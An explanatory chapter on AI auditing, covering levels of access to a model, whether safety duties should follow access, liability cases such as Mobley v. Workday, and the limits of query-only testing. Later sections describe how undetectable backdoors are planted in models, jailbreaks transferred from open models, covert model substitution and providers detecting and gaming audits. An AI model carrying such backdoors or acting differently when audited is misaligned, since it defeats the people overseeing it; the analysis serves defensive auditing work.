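# Assigning AI safety duties according to who can inspect the model

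## Who can see what inside an AI model

An AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Several organisations usually handle the same model. One trains it, another may adapt it, a third puts it to use, and outsiders may test it. Any of them could check it for safety, but they cannot all run the same checks because they have different access to it. One proposal is to assign each safety duty to a party with the access needed to carry it out. Judging that proposal requires some knowledge of the kinds of access and who has them.

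In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI model to write notes from recorded consultations. The company that trained the model sells access to it over the internet. A start-up bought that access, trained the model a little further on medical transcripts, and sold the result to the hospital. Before the original model was released, an outside testing group spent a week sending it questions. The hospital's notes later begin to leave out symptoms that patients report through an interpreter.

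The hospital can compare recordings with notes, and it knows which patients came back sicker, but it cannot tell whether the fault came from the start-up's transcripts or was already in the developer's model. The start-up can compare the model before and after its own training and count how many of its transcripts involved an interpreter, but it has never seen the developer's training data. The testers never examined the start-up's version. The developer can inspect the model's internals and search the original training data, but it has none of the hospital's recordings and may not know that a hospital is using its model.

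*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an imaginary financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can match its logs against its prompts. The model's provider can test whether someone poisoned the data used to adapt the model. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to experiment on a stand-in model, and its conclusion deserves less confidence. People who investigate real AI failures work from a similar pattern.

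### What there is to see

Most current models are neural networks, which are very long chains of simple arithmetic. The **weights** are the numbers in that arithmetic that the network learned during training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have billions of weights.

A toy network with three weights, 2, −1 and 0.5, multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by −1, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by 0.5. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the sum is 5 and the output is 2.5. The 5 is an **activation**, an intermediate value the network computes while it processes a particular input. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

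A **gradient** measures how fast the output, or an error score computed from it, changes when one of the numbers behind it changes slightly. In the toy network, a small increase in the first weight raises the output by 1.5 times that amount. Training consists of repeatedly computing these gradients and adjusting the weights to reduce errors. Gradients can also be computed for the inputs, and anyone trying to make a model fail can use them to find which change to the input will push the output the wrong way.

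**Training data** is the text, images or other material from which the model learned. **Fine-tuning** is further training on more data, usually to suit the model to one task, as the start-up did with its transcripts. An **API**, or application programming interface, is a set of rules for sending requests from one piece of software to another. A company that offers its model through an API lets customers send inputs and receive outputs while the weights stay on its own servers. **Tokens** are the words or pieces of words in which language models write. Before writing each one, the model computes a probability for every possible token. Users normally see only the token it selects.

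### Four kinds of access

The vocabulary in common use comes largely from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which takes three of its four terms from software testing and adds the fourth.

With black-box access, a person can send the model inputs of their own design and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access covers the full system, including weights, activations and gradients, and allows the person to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access provides information about how the developer built the model and how people use it, including training data, source code, documentation, training settings, deployment details and internal test results. It can range from a short public summary of the model to the complete training records.

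Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box access", in which an evaluator can run any procedure on the model's internals through an interface but cannot copy the weights. The table below is a simplified version of theirs.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test questions; attacks written by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
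| Attacks borrowed from another model; automated search without gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by gradients, alone or combined with other methods | No | No | Yes | No |
| Attacks on the model's internal activations | No | No | Yes | No |
| Interpretability: working out what the internal computations do | No | No | Yes | No |
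| Fine-tuning | No | No (later authors: yes, through an interface) | Yes | No |
| Review of the developer's methods, data and source code | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tests designed to fill gaps in the developer's own | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | Yes | No |

De facto white-box access would match the white-box column in every row except the last.

An attack, in this table, is an input or intervention meant to make the model fail, and evaluators use attacks to learn how badly a model can behave. The toy network shows why gradients help. Someone without the weights can still measure how the output responds to the first input by changing that input from 3 to 3.1 and seeing the output move from 2.5 to 2.6. But this takes an extra query for each input number, and a real model has a great many. Casper and colleagues describe a number of black-box and grey-box attacks as inefficient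 versions of white-box ones, since they use many queries to estimate what someone with the weights could compute directly. An attacker can get around this with a borrowed attack, using gradients to build an attack on an open model and then trying it on a closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, were made this way. Gradients help less with language models than with image models, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. This is part of the reason to attack the activations, which do vary smoothly.

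Queries can show that a model has a fault by turning up an input that triggers it, but no finite number of them proves that a fault is absent. Interpretability offers a different kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. If an auditor worries that a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal, black-box access only lets the auditor try examples. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do so, the model probably has no information about the user's politics to tailor its answers to. The logic is sound, but this result may be rare, because a capable model that has just read a user's political label will very likely carry some trace of it. Finding that trace does not prove that the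 model acts on it.

The fine-tuning row needs explaining because the terms for levels of access are now used differently. Several companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The customer sends examples, and the company trains the model on its own computers without releasing the weights. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class this as grey-box access and reserve "white-box" for cases where the evaluator can also choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. From here on, fine-tuning through an API counts as grey-box.

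Other authors classify access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, which fits poorly because fine-tuning is something one does to a model, not information about its history. It also treats a view of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues treat it as black-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for the logs, prompts and document stores that a business keeps around a model it bought, which would count here as outside-the-box information. To understand a report that testers had "grey-box access", a reader therefore needs a list of what they could actually do.

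Most of these authors agree that black-, grey- and white-box access are successive levels, each including the one before, and that outside-the-box access is separate from them. Brundage and colleagues state this outright, and Charnock and colleagues base their scheme on it, distinguishing access to the model from information about it. The technique table reflects the same separation, since white-box access does not allow any of the reviews of data and methods, and outside-the-box access alone does not let anyone query the model.

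Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples. According to the report, most public releases of weights do not include the training code or datasets; BLOOM, which the research group BigScience released with its weights, code and data, is an exception. So a student with a copy of DeepSeek R1 can read every weight but cannot look up the data the model was trained on.

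The two kinds of access help each other. Fine-tuning a model well takes carefully chosen settings, which a developer may have spent weeks or months finding. An evaluator who gets those settings along with the weights doesn't have to repeat that work. An evaluator who knows which tests the developer has already run can spend time on others.

### What each party usually holds

The following chapters discuss six kinds of party. The developer trains the model and releases it or offers it as a service. A modifier fine-tunes or otherwise changes a model that someone else trained. A deployer uses a model, or a product built on one, in its own work. An external evaluator tests the model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Government bodies also test some models, and anyone can download open weights.

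| Party | Usual access to the model | What it knows of how the model was made | What it knows of how people use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | White-box | Training data, code, records, internal test results | Traffic through its own service; little about downloaded copies |
| Modifier | Grey-box through a fine-tuning interface; white-box if it began with open weights | Its own fine-tuning data; seldom the original training data | What its customers report |
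| Deployer | Black-box | Public documentation and whatever the supplier passes on | Real users, real inputs, logs and outcomes |
| External evaluator | Mostly black-box; more by agreement | What the developer chooses to share | Usually little |
| Government body | From black-box to special versions with safeguards off | Depends on agreements and legal powers | Incident reports and complaints |
| Downloader of open weights | White-box | Usually neither training data nor training code | Its own use only |

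One organisation can fill several of these roles. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines is a deployer with white-box access. A developer that sells a chatbot is also the deployer of its own model.

Developers have the most information about a model, and outsiders have no easy way to get what they lack. Training data is the clearest example. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores companies on disclosure, gives OpenAI a score of zero on whether it explains how it acquired its data. OpenAI's account of its o3 and o4-mini models lists the public internet, material from partners, and information from users and trainers as data sources, but gives little more detail.

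External evaluators have depended on what developers were willing to give. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Accounts differ on how early testers get access. OpenAI says it has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, whereas Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before launch. Apollo does such testing itself, so it knows the practice first-hand but also has an interest in wider access.

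This row of the table is changing. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) reports that heads of leading AI companies have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who are external but work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI signed its first four agreements on November 16, although the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks they provide weaker access than its chief executive had promised.

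Government bodies can sometimes get versions of a model that no customer sees. OpenAI reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute ran hacking tests on its models in 2026, the filters against cyber misuse were switched off to measure the models' underlying capabilities. How far such access goes elsewhere is hard to establish. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not made it public the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

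Modifiers can unintentionally make a model more dangerous by improving an ability that also has harmful uses or by weakening a safety feature, and they may know too little about the original model to notice. The developer knows the original but cannot foresee every change that others will make to it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points to both gaps in knowledge. In the hospital case, the start-up and the developer might therefore each examine everything they have and still miss the fault.

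The deployer sees the least of the model itself but the most of its effects. Most businesses that use AI buy it from someone else, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that people most often first notice an incident at these businesses. For some questions, the deployer's records matter more than the weights. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that inputs and outputs may be enough to show whether an application has unlawfully discriminated against people, but that checking a system that recommends loans might require personal data about the applicants. The lender has that data, but the company that trained the model ordinarily does not.

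## The argument that duties should follow access

In the loan example, it seems natural to make the lender responsible for the checks that need applicants' data and the developer responsible for those that need the model's internals. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A party can have a duty to check something only if it is able to check it.
2. Each check requires a certain kind of access.
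3. Parties differ in the access they have.
4. So the duty to run a check belongs to the parties that have the access it requires.

The first premise is a case of "ought implies can", the principle that nobody has an obligation to do the impossible. Philosophers usually trace this principle to Immanuel Kant. A business that reaches a model through an API cannot search its weights for a hidden flaw. A law requiring this search would lead to fines for a failure the business could not avoid, or to signed forms certifying a search that never happened.

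The principle rules out parties that can't run a check, but it doesn't imply that everyone who can run one must. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download an open-weight model and test it for bias, and nobody thinks they all have a duty to. To reach its conclusion, the argument also needs a reason for choosing among the parties that can run the check.

One argument that duties should follow access comes from the economics of accident law. American courts had long used the Learned Hand test, named after a judge, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The court has to work out both costs itself. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed that the court should decide only which party was best placed to compare those costs and act on the comparison,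 and leave the loss with that party. Lawyers call this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Because it pays for the harm if it does nothing, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

Suppose 200 employers use the same AI model to score job applications, and a fault in the model does $10,000 of expected harm a year at each of them, or $2 million in all. Each employer could detect the fault with test applications for $4,000, or $800,000 in all, but none could remove it. The developer could find and remove it once for $300,000, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. But suppose instead that the fault comes from one employer's instructing the model to favour "recent graduates". That employer could find the fault by rereading a paragraph, while the developer would have to check the instructions of all 200 customers, nearly all of which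 are harmless.

### Who holds versions of it

Voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, contains a careful version of the rule. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) would make developers responsible for the risk-management tasks for which they have "access to information, capability, or opportunity to develop capability". This applies only if they have enough of these to do something useful, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. Developers would therefore run the tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, including tests for dangerous capabilities. They would also have to foresee misuse, take precautions against it, and give customers and auditors the information they need.

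Under the same rule, businesses that build on the model have different duties. They should work out the risks of their own use, ask the developer for information they lack, and report serious faults to it. A business that substantially fine-tunes a model should also consider following the developer's guidance, for instance by testing and documenting its own training data.

This wording goes further than the four-step argument because it covers tasks that a party could learn to do, as well as those it reasonably believes it might be able to do. A developer could not escape the duty by pointing out that it has never built a test for whether its model helps with biological weapons.

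The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, makes a simpler version of this argument. Its position paper *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (June 2026) argues that a company's responsibilities should fit its role. Companies would get duties they can carry out with the information they have, which would avoid "unworkable obligations for things outside of their control". BSA relies on the division of knowledge already described, in which developers know how they built a model and deployers know how they use it. BSA cites privacy law as a precedent, because in many countries it distinguishes the company that decides how and why to process personal data from the company that processes it on the first one's instructions.

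BSA's members have a stake in how these duties are divided. In a July letter to the US Senate's commerce committee, BSA (2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere, Salesforce and Workday among its members. Many members sell software to other businesses, so a rule that ties duties to the use of AI puts many of those duties on their customers. In the letter, BSA also opposes routine reporting to regulators, asks for protection of trade secrets, and calls for a federal law that would override state rules. In May, BSA had opposed the liability provisions of a Colorado bill and asked for a framework that held companies accountable for risks within their control.

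These positions are in tension. If regulators receive no regular information, only the developer can check its work, and nobody else can tell how well it does so. BSA accepts that regulators may request documents where a violation may have occurred, but a regulator that sees only a model's outputs may have trouble suspecting one. Still, the commercial interest doesn't make the rule wrong, and Barrett and colleagues, working at a university, reached a similar division of tasks.

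### Trouble with the premises

The third premise is true, but it describes arrangements that people can change. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study supported by Microsoft, observe that knowledge of risks tends to stay with whichever company in the supply chain has it, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. A customer could require the supplier's test results by contract, and a law could require the supplier to admit outside testers. One could therefore reverse the argument, first deciding who ought to check a model and then giving them the access to do it.

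A defender of the rule can reply that some kinds of access are much harder to share than others. A developer can easily send a customer a summary of test results, but it cannot take back a leaked copy of its weights, and its training data may contain personal information. The sensible amendment is to count the access a party could reasonably get as well as the access it has. Barrett and colleagues come close to this when they include the opportunity to develop a capability. The amended rule is fairer but harder to apply, since the parties will disagree about what is reasonable.

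The first premise has a more awkward problem. If only those who can check have a duty to check, a company can escape the duty by making sure that it can't. An employer that keeps no record of applicants' ages cannot compare how often it rejects older and younger people. Something like this has come up in *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over AI hiring software. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from the company contained no ages. There may be good reasons for not holding such data, including privacy, but nobody can use those records alone to find out whether age made a difference.

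In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) relays the same worry about legal liability, that operators of AI programs could escape it by failing to control those programs. Kolt instead suggests considering each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it afterwards.

The standard view in moral philosophy is that an inability does not excuse people who brought it on themselves. A driver too drunk to brake in time is still to blame, because the driver could have stayed sober. Similarly, an employer that could have kept the records had a duty to keep them or find another way of checking. This reasoning applies clearly to a company that gave up an ability it once had, but less clearly to one that never had the ability and never looked into getting it. The Berkeley wording covers the second kind of company, but BSA's may not, since it starts from the information a company has access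 to.

The second premise is incomplete because checking takes skill and money as well as access. A five-person recruitment agency that downloads an open-weight model has the same access to its weights as a national laboratory, but will probably learn nothing from them. Reed and colleagues note that firms adapting a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, although they work closest to where the harm occurs. On copyright, *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) quotes a UK government assessment that smaller firms will have fewer resources to find out whether the models they use comply, whichever policy the government adopts.

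Small firms that lack the skill to test a model can hire an external evaluator. But if 200 of them each pay for an audit of the same model, together they will spend far more than one audit at the developer would cost. Hirschoff and Calabresi's reasoning then favours moving the test up the supply chain to the developer. Each small firm would still have to find out whether anyone had done the test.

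Even with those repairs, the argument assumes that for every check, some party has the access to run it. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk may come from the interaction of components made by different companies, and may not appear until a business uses the finished system. The missing symptoms in the hospital's AI notes could be such a risk. If duties follow access, nobody has the duty to check for it unless the parties also have a duty to combine what they know.

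### Five duties and one employer

So far, "duty" has meant a duty to check. Arguments about AI often use the word for other obligations too, some of which depend much less on access.

| Duty | What it involves | What a party needs in order to carry it out | Does access settle who has it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To test | Looking for faults | Suitable access, skill and money | Largely |
| To repair | Removing a fault or its effects | The power to change the part that causes it | Largely |
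| To disclose | Telling others what one knows | The information | Partly |
| To obtain evidence before use | Getting grounds to think a system is fit for its purpose, and holding off without them | The freedom to ask and to refuse | Very little |
| To answer for harm | Explaining it, paying for it or accepting a penalty | A connection to the harm, and the means to pay | Very little |

At one of the 200 employers, software sends each application to the developer's model through an API, along with the job description and the employer's instructions. The model returns a score out of 100, and recruiters interview the applicants with the highest scores. The employer has only black-box access to the model.

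The employer can test the model by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the year of graduation and comparing the scores. If it knows applicants' ages, it can also compare whom it interviewed with whom it turned away. It cannot examine the activations or search the training data. The developer can do both, but it doesn't know how the employer worded its instructions or that recruiters ignore every score below 70. The argument from access works well here, because it would be pointless to order the employer to inspect the weights and wasteful to order the developer to test every customer's hiring process.

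Suppose the tests show that applicants who graduated before 1990 score six points lower than otherwise identical applicants who graduated in 2015. The employer can remove dates from applications, rewrite its instructions, or have a person review applications that fall just short. If the cause lies in the weights, only the developer can remove it. The argument is strong for repair too, although repair requires access to change the system rather than just inspect it. An external evaluator with a full copy of the model could trace the gap to its source but still be unable to correct the version that customers use.

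Access limits what each party can disclose, because nobody can report what they do not know. It doesn't determine whom they should tell, or how much. The developer should warn customers if its own tests showed lower scores for older applicants. The employer should report the gap it found, because the other 199 employers probably have it as well. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) recommends that developers explain the intended uses of a system and that deployers report what they changed and what happened.

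But passing on information does not determine who must act on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) studies EU rules for AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It concludes that obligations based on disclosure by the provider do not adequately address cases where several companies contribute to the result and responsibility is split among them. In the hiring case, the developer might publish a warning about older applicants and leave the problem to the employer, while the employer waits for a better model.

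Before signing the contract, the employer could have asked the developer for the results of bias tests on hiring tasks or for an external evaluator's report, or tried the model on last year's applications. None of this requires access to the model's internals. If the results were poor or the developer refused to provide any, the employer could have kept reading applications by hand. Being unable to check a system is a reason not to rely on it, so having only black-box access does not excuse the employer for buying the system without such evidence. NTIA likewise holds that some systems should not be used until an independent party has evaluated them. BSA itself describes deployers as deciding when and how to use a particular AI technology, which supports the point.

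A small employer's refusal can achieve only so much, because the employer has little bargaining power over a large developer. If every supplier declines to provide evidence, the duty becomes a ban on using AI for hiring. For low-stakes work, such as drafting a staff newsletter, the cost of collecting evidence could easily exceed any harm it prevented. These are good reasons to demand more evidence for riskier uses and to make suppliers produce it, but they don't support the idea that a party without access has no duty to ask.

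Suppose a hiring model scores a 58-year-old applicant too low and the employer rejects her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) contrasts the economic approach, historically the dominant one, with theories based on justice, rights and duties. If the purpose of a lawsuit is to let someone who was wronged seek a remedy from whoever wronged her, it matters that the employer rejected her, and the cost of inspecting the weights is irrelevant. Employers already answer for their recruiters' decisions, even though they cannot inspect the recruiters' minds.

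Control explains more of this than the ability to inspect the model does. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source software project Drupal, argues that responsibility should fall on those who controlled the choices that made the harm possible. Several parties may be responsible for the same harm because each controlled a different opportunity to prevent it. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and many American states can hold a bar liable for serving a drunk customer who later hurts someone. In the hiring case, the developer controlled the model's training and release, and the employer controlled whether a person looked at the applications the model scored badly.

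Knowledge still affects responsibility to some extent. Reed and colleagues note that liability for the failure of a machine or an agent depends on what people could have foreseen and what precautions they took, so the law does not hold them responsible for every failure. An employer deceived by false test results has a better defence than one that never asked for any. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI, with companies further up the chain sharing it according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

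The economic approach also gives little support to excusing the employer altogether. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the work of the economist Steven Shavell to explain that liability should sit with the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost, but that where several parties can reduce it, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. An employer that never has to pay for a biased rejection has less reason to demand evidence from its supplier.

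The vendor's side of this argument is before a court in *Mobley v. Workday*. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco let applicants aged 40 or over pursue their age-discrimination claim together, finding that they met the low bar for doing so at that stage. More than 15,000 people have since joined. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday's filings of November 10, 2026 describe the company as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each customer chooses which screening features to switch on and how to configure them, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also argues that for the great majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored or sorted them. The judge will hear the motions on March 9, 2027.

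If a court accepted the vendor's argument about control in such a case, and the employer then escaped liability because it could not see inside the software, the applicant would have nobody to hold responsible. Colorado's 2026 law tries to avoid that result by dividing fault between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the law also voids contract terms that would indemnify a company for its own discrimination.

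## What can be learned from queries alone

Most external evaluators have had only black-box access, so much of the public evidence about AI safety comes from people sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. The value of that evidence depends on how they chose the inputs, which model produced the outputs, and whether its provider knew about the test.

### What a clean result is worth

The hospital whose AI notes left out symptoms can check the notes against recordings. Suppose it checks 3,000 consultations chosen at random and finds nothing missing. The model may still fail occasionally, since a random sample can miss the bad cases by chance. But a clean sample becomes less likely as the failure rate rises, so the hospital can use the result to put an upper bound on that rate.

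Let p be the true share of consultations on which the model fails. One random consultation goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, the hospital rules out any value of p that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The largest value it can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n random trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

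If 3,000 consultations show no faults, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A model that failed at that rate would still pass the hospital's check about one time in twenty, and would produce about 1,000 faulty notes over a million consultations. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero.

| Random queries, no failures | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
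|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Sending queries takes little work, but judging the answers may take a lot, because someone at the hospital has to listen to the recordings. The bound assumes this person spots every failure. If they miss half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat audits in general as hypothesis tests and point out that the result depends on what the auditor presumes. An auditor who presumes that a model complies needs evidence of failure to conclude otherwise, and 3,000 queries without a failure provide none. An auditor who presumes a failure rate above 0.1% can reject that presumption after the same 3,000 queries. Providers gain by handing over as little data as possible when compliance is presumed, but have a reason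 to supply more when failure is presumed. New York City's rules on hiring software require "statistically significant" audits but do not specify which presumption applies.

Cen and Alur also warn that reusing data across audits invalidates the statistics. If a developer repairs a model using the failures found in an audit, and the model then passes the same 3,000 questions, the 3/n bound no longer holds because the developer has fitted the model to those questions.

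### Inputs outside the sample

The rule of three applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. If 2% of the hospital's consultations go through an interpreter, its 3,000 checks include about 60 of them. The bound for that group is 3/60, so the model could be leaving out symptoms in up to 5% of interpreted consultations. To get that bound down to 0.1%, the hospital would have to check 3,000 interpreted consultations. An outside tester would struggle to draw a suitable sample without the hospital's records.

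Random sampling does even worse with rare triggers. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular eight-letter code. There are about 209 billion possible codes, so a tester who tried a million at random would have roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding the right one. Someone who knows the code can set off the behaviour every time. Jailbreaks pose a similar problem because an attacker who finds one can keep using it, even if ordinary users would rarely type anything like it.

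Evaluators search for such inputs deliberately, but if they find none, they can't apply the 3/n bound, because the inputs they tried are not a random sample of what an attacker might try. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and can activate with a secret trigger.

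Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be found with any feasible number of queries. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor and charges applicants to tell them how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate.

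The trick uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company adds a component to the model that treats a few digits of each application as a signature on the rest, and overrides the model's decision only if the signature is valid. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that triggers the override. Even having many doctored applications would not help the bank produce a new one.

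The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures can be built from any such function. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart, and no efficient tester can use queries to tell the counterpart's models from models from the original procedure. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible input.

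An inspector with the weights might notice the signature-checking component, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. Their second theorem concerns a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It covers random Fourier features, a simple kind of network with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and never trained. The dishonest company draws those weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret to an input flips the model's decision. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient inspector can tell the backdoored network from an honest one, assuming that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve efficiently.

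White-box access therefore does not guarantee protection against a dishonest trainer, at least for networks of this kind. It is unclear whether the second result extends to large language models, because their developers adjust the weights through long training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern would survive it. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor also reveals its secret to anyone who sees an input before and after the change.

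More recent work limits who could plant such a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who influences training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the trigger too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In tests on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, and the proof doesn't cover anyone who writes the weights directly or controls the randomness in training. A bank with only query access therefore has to rely on the honesty of whoever trained its model.

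### Which model answered

An evaluator tests a model in June, and in September a customer queries an API that offers a model of the same name. By then the provider may be running a compressed copy to save money, a fine-tuned version, or a different model. The evaluator's results may not apply to any of these.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check using only text. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each because language models vary their answers. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. Writing R for an answer from the trusted copy and A for one from the API, the distance between the two sources is

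average match(R, R) + average match(A, A) − 2 × average match(R, A)

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the API match at 14, and one answer from each match at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. Identical models would give a distance near zero. To estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance of at least 6, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random piles and recomputes the distance.

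Gao and colleagues first tested models they had compressed or otherwise altered themselves. Using ten answers to each of 25 prompts, they detected the change a median of 77.4% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from another company. Together AI's services passed every test; the paper discloses that coauthor Liang co-founded that company. A difference does not prove dishonesty or lower quality, but only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter a model's answers.

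A provider that wants to avoid detection can substitute another model only some of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a compressed model into those of the original. When a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. Token probabilities gave a stronger signal, but using them requires grey-box access, which several providers didn't offer, and a genuine copy of the model for comparison.

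Text-only tests have improved since. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that prompts a model for random digits or coin flips, because each model departs from true randomness in its own way. In trials on commercial models, when a substitute handled 30% of requests, the test detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. These figures cover only pairs of models whose answers differ enough to tell apart. If the substitute is already in the test's library, the test can also estimate its share of requests to within four percentage points. But the paper cites work in which a weaker model, after fine-tuning, imitated the fingerprint of a stronger one.

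Model substitution seems to be most common among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and 37% through the resellers. Measured harmfulness ranged from below the official model's level to nearly twice as high, so a researcher who ran a safety test through one of these services could have published results about a different model. Passing the check once is weak evidence, because a reseller can switch models the next day.

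Gao and colleagues note that answers collected earlier from the same API can serve as the reference. An evaluator could therefore save a few hundred answers during testing and publish a comparison whenever customers suspect a change. The comparison would show that something had changed but not whether the change mattered, and developers have good reasons to update their models. Cryptography or special hardware can provide firmer proof of which model ran, but only if the provider cooperates.

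### When the provider recognises the audit

Even if the right model is running, its provider may treat an auditor's queries differently from everyone else's. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, recount a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching adverts. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the scam adverts they would have found. The regulators saw fewer scams, although Meta had not started filtering them systematically.

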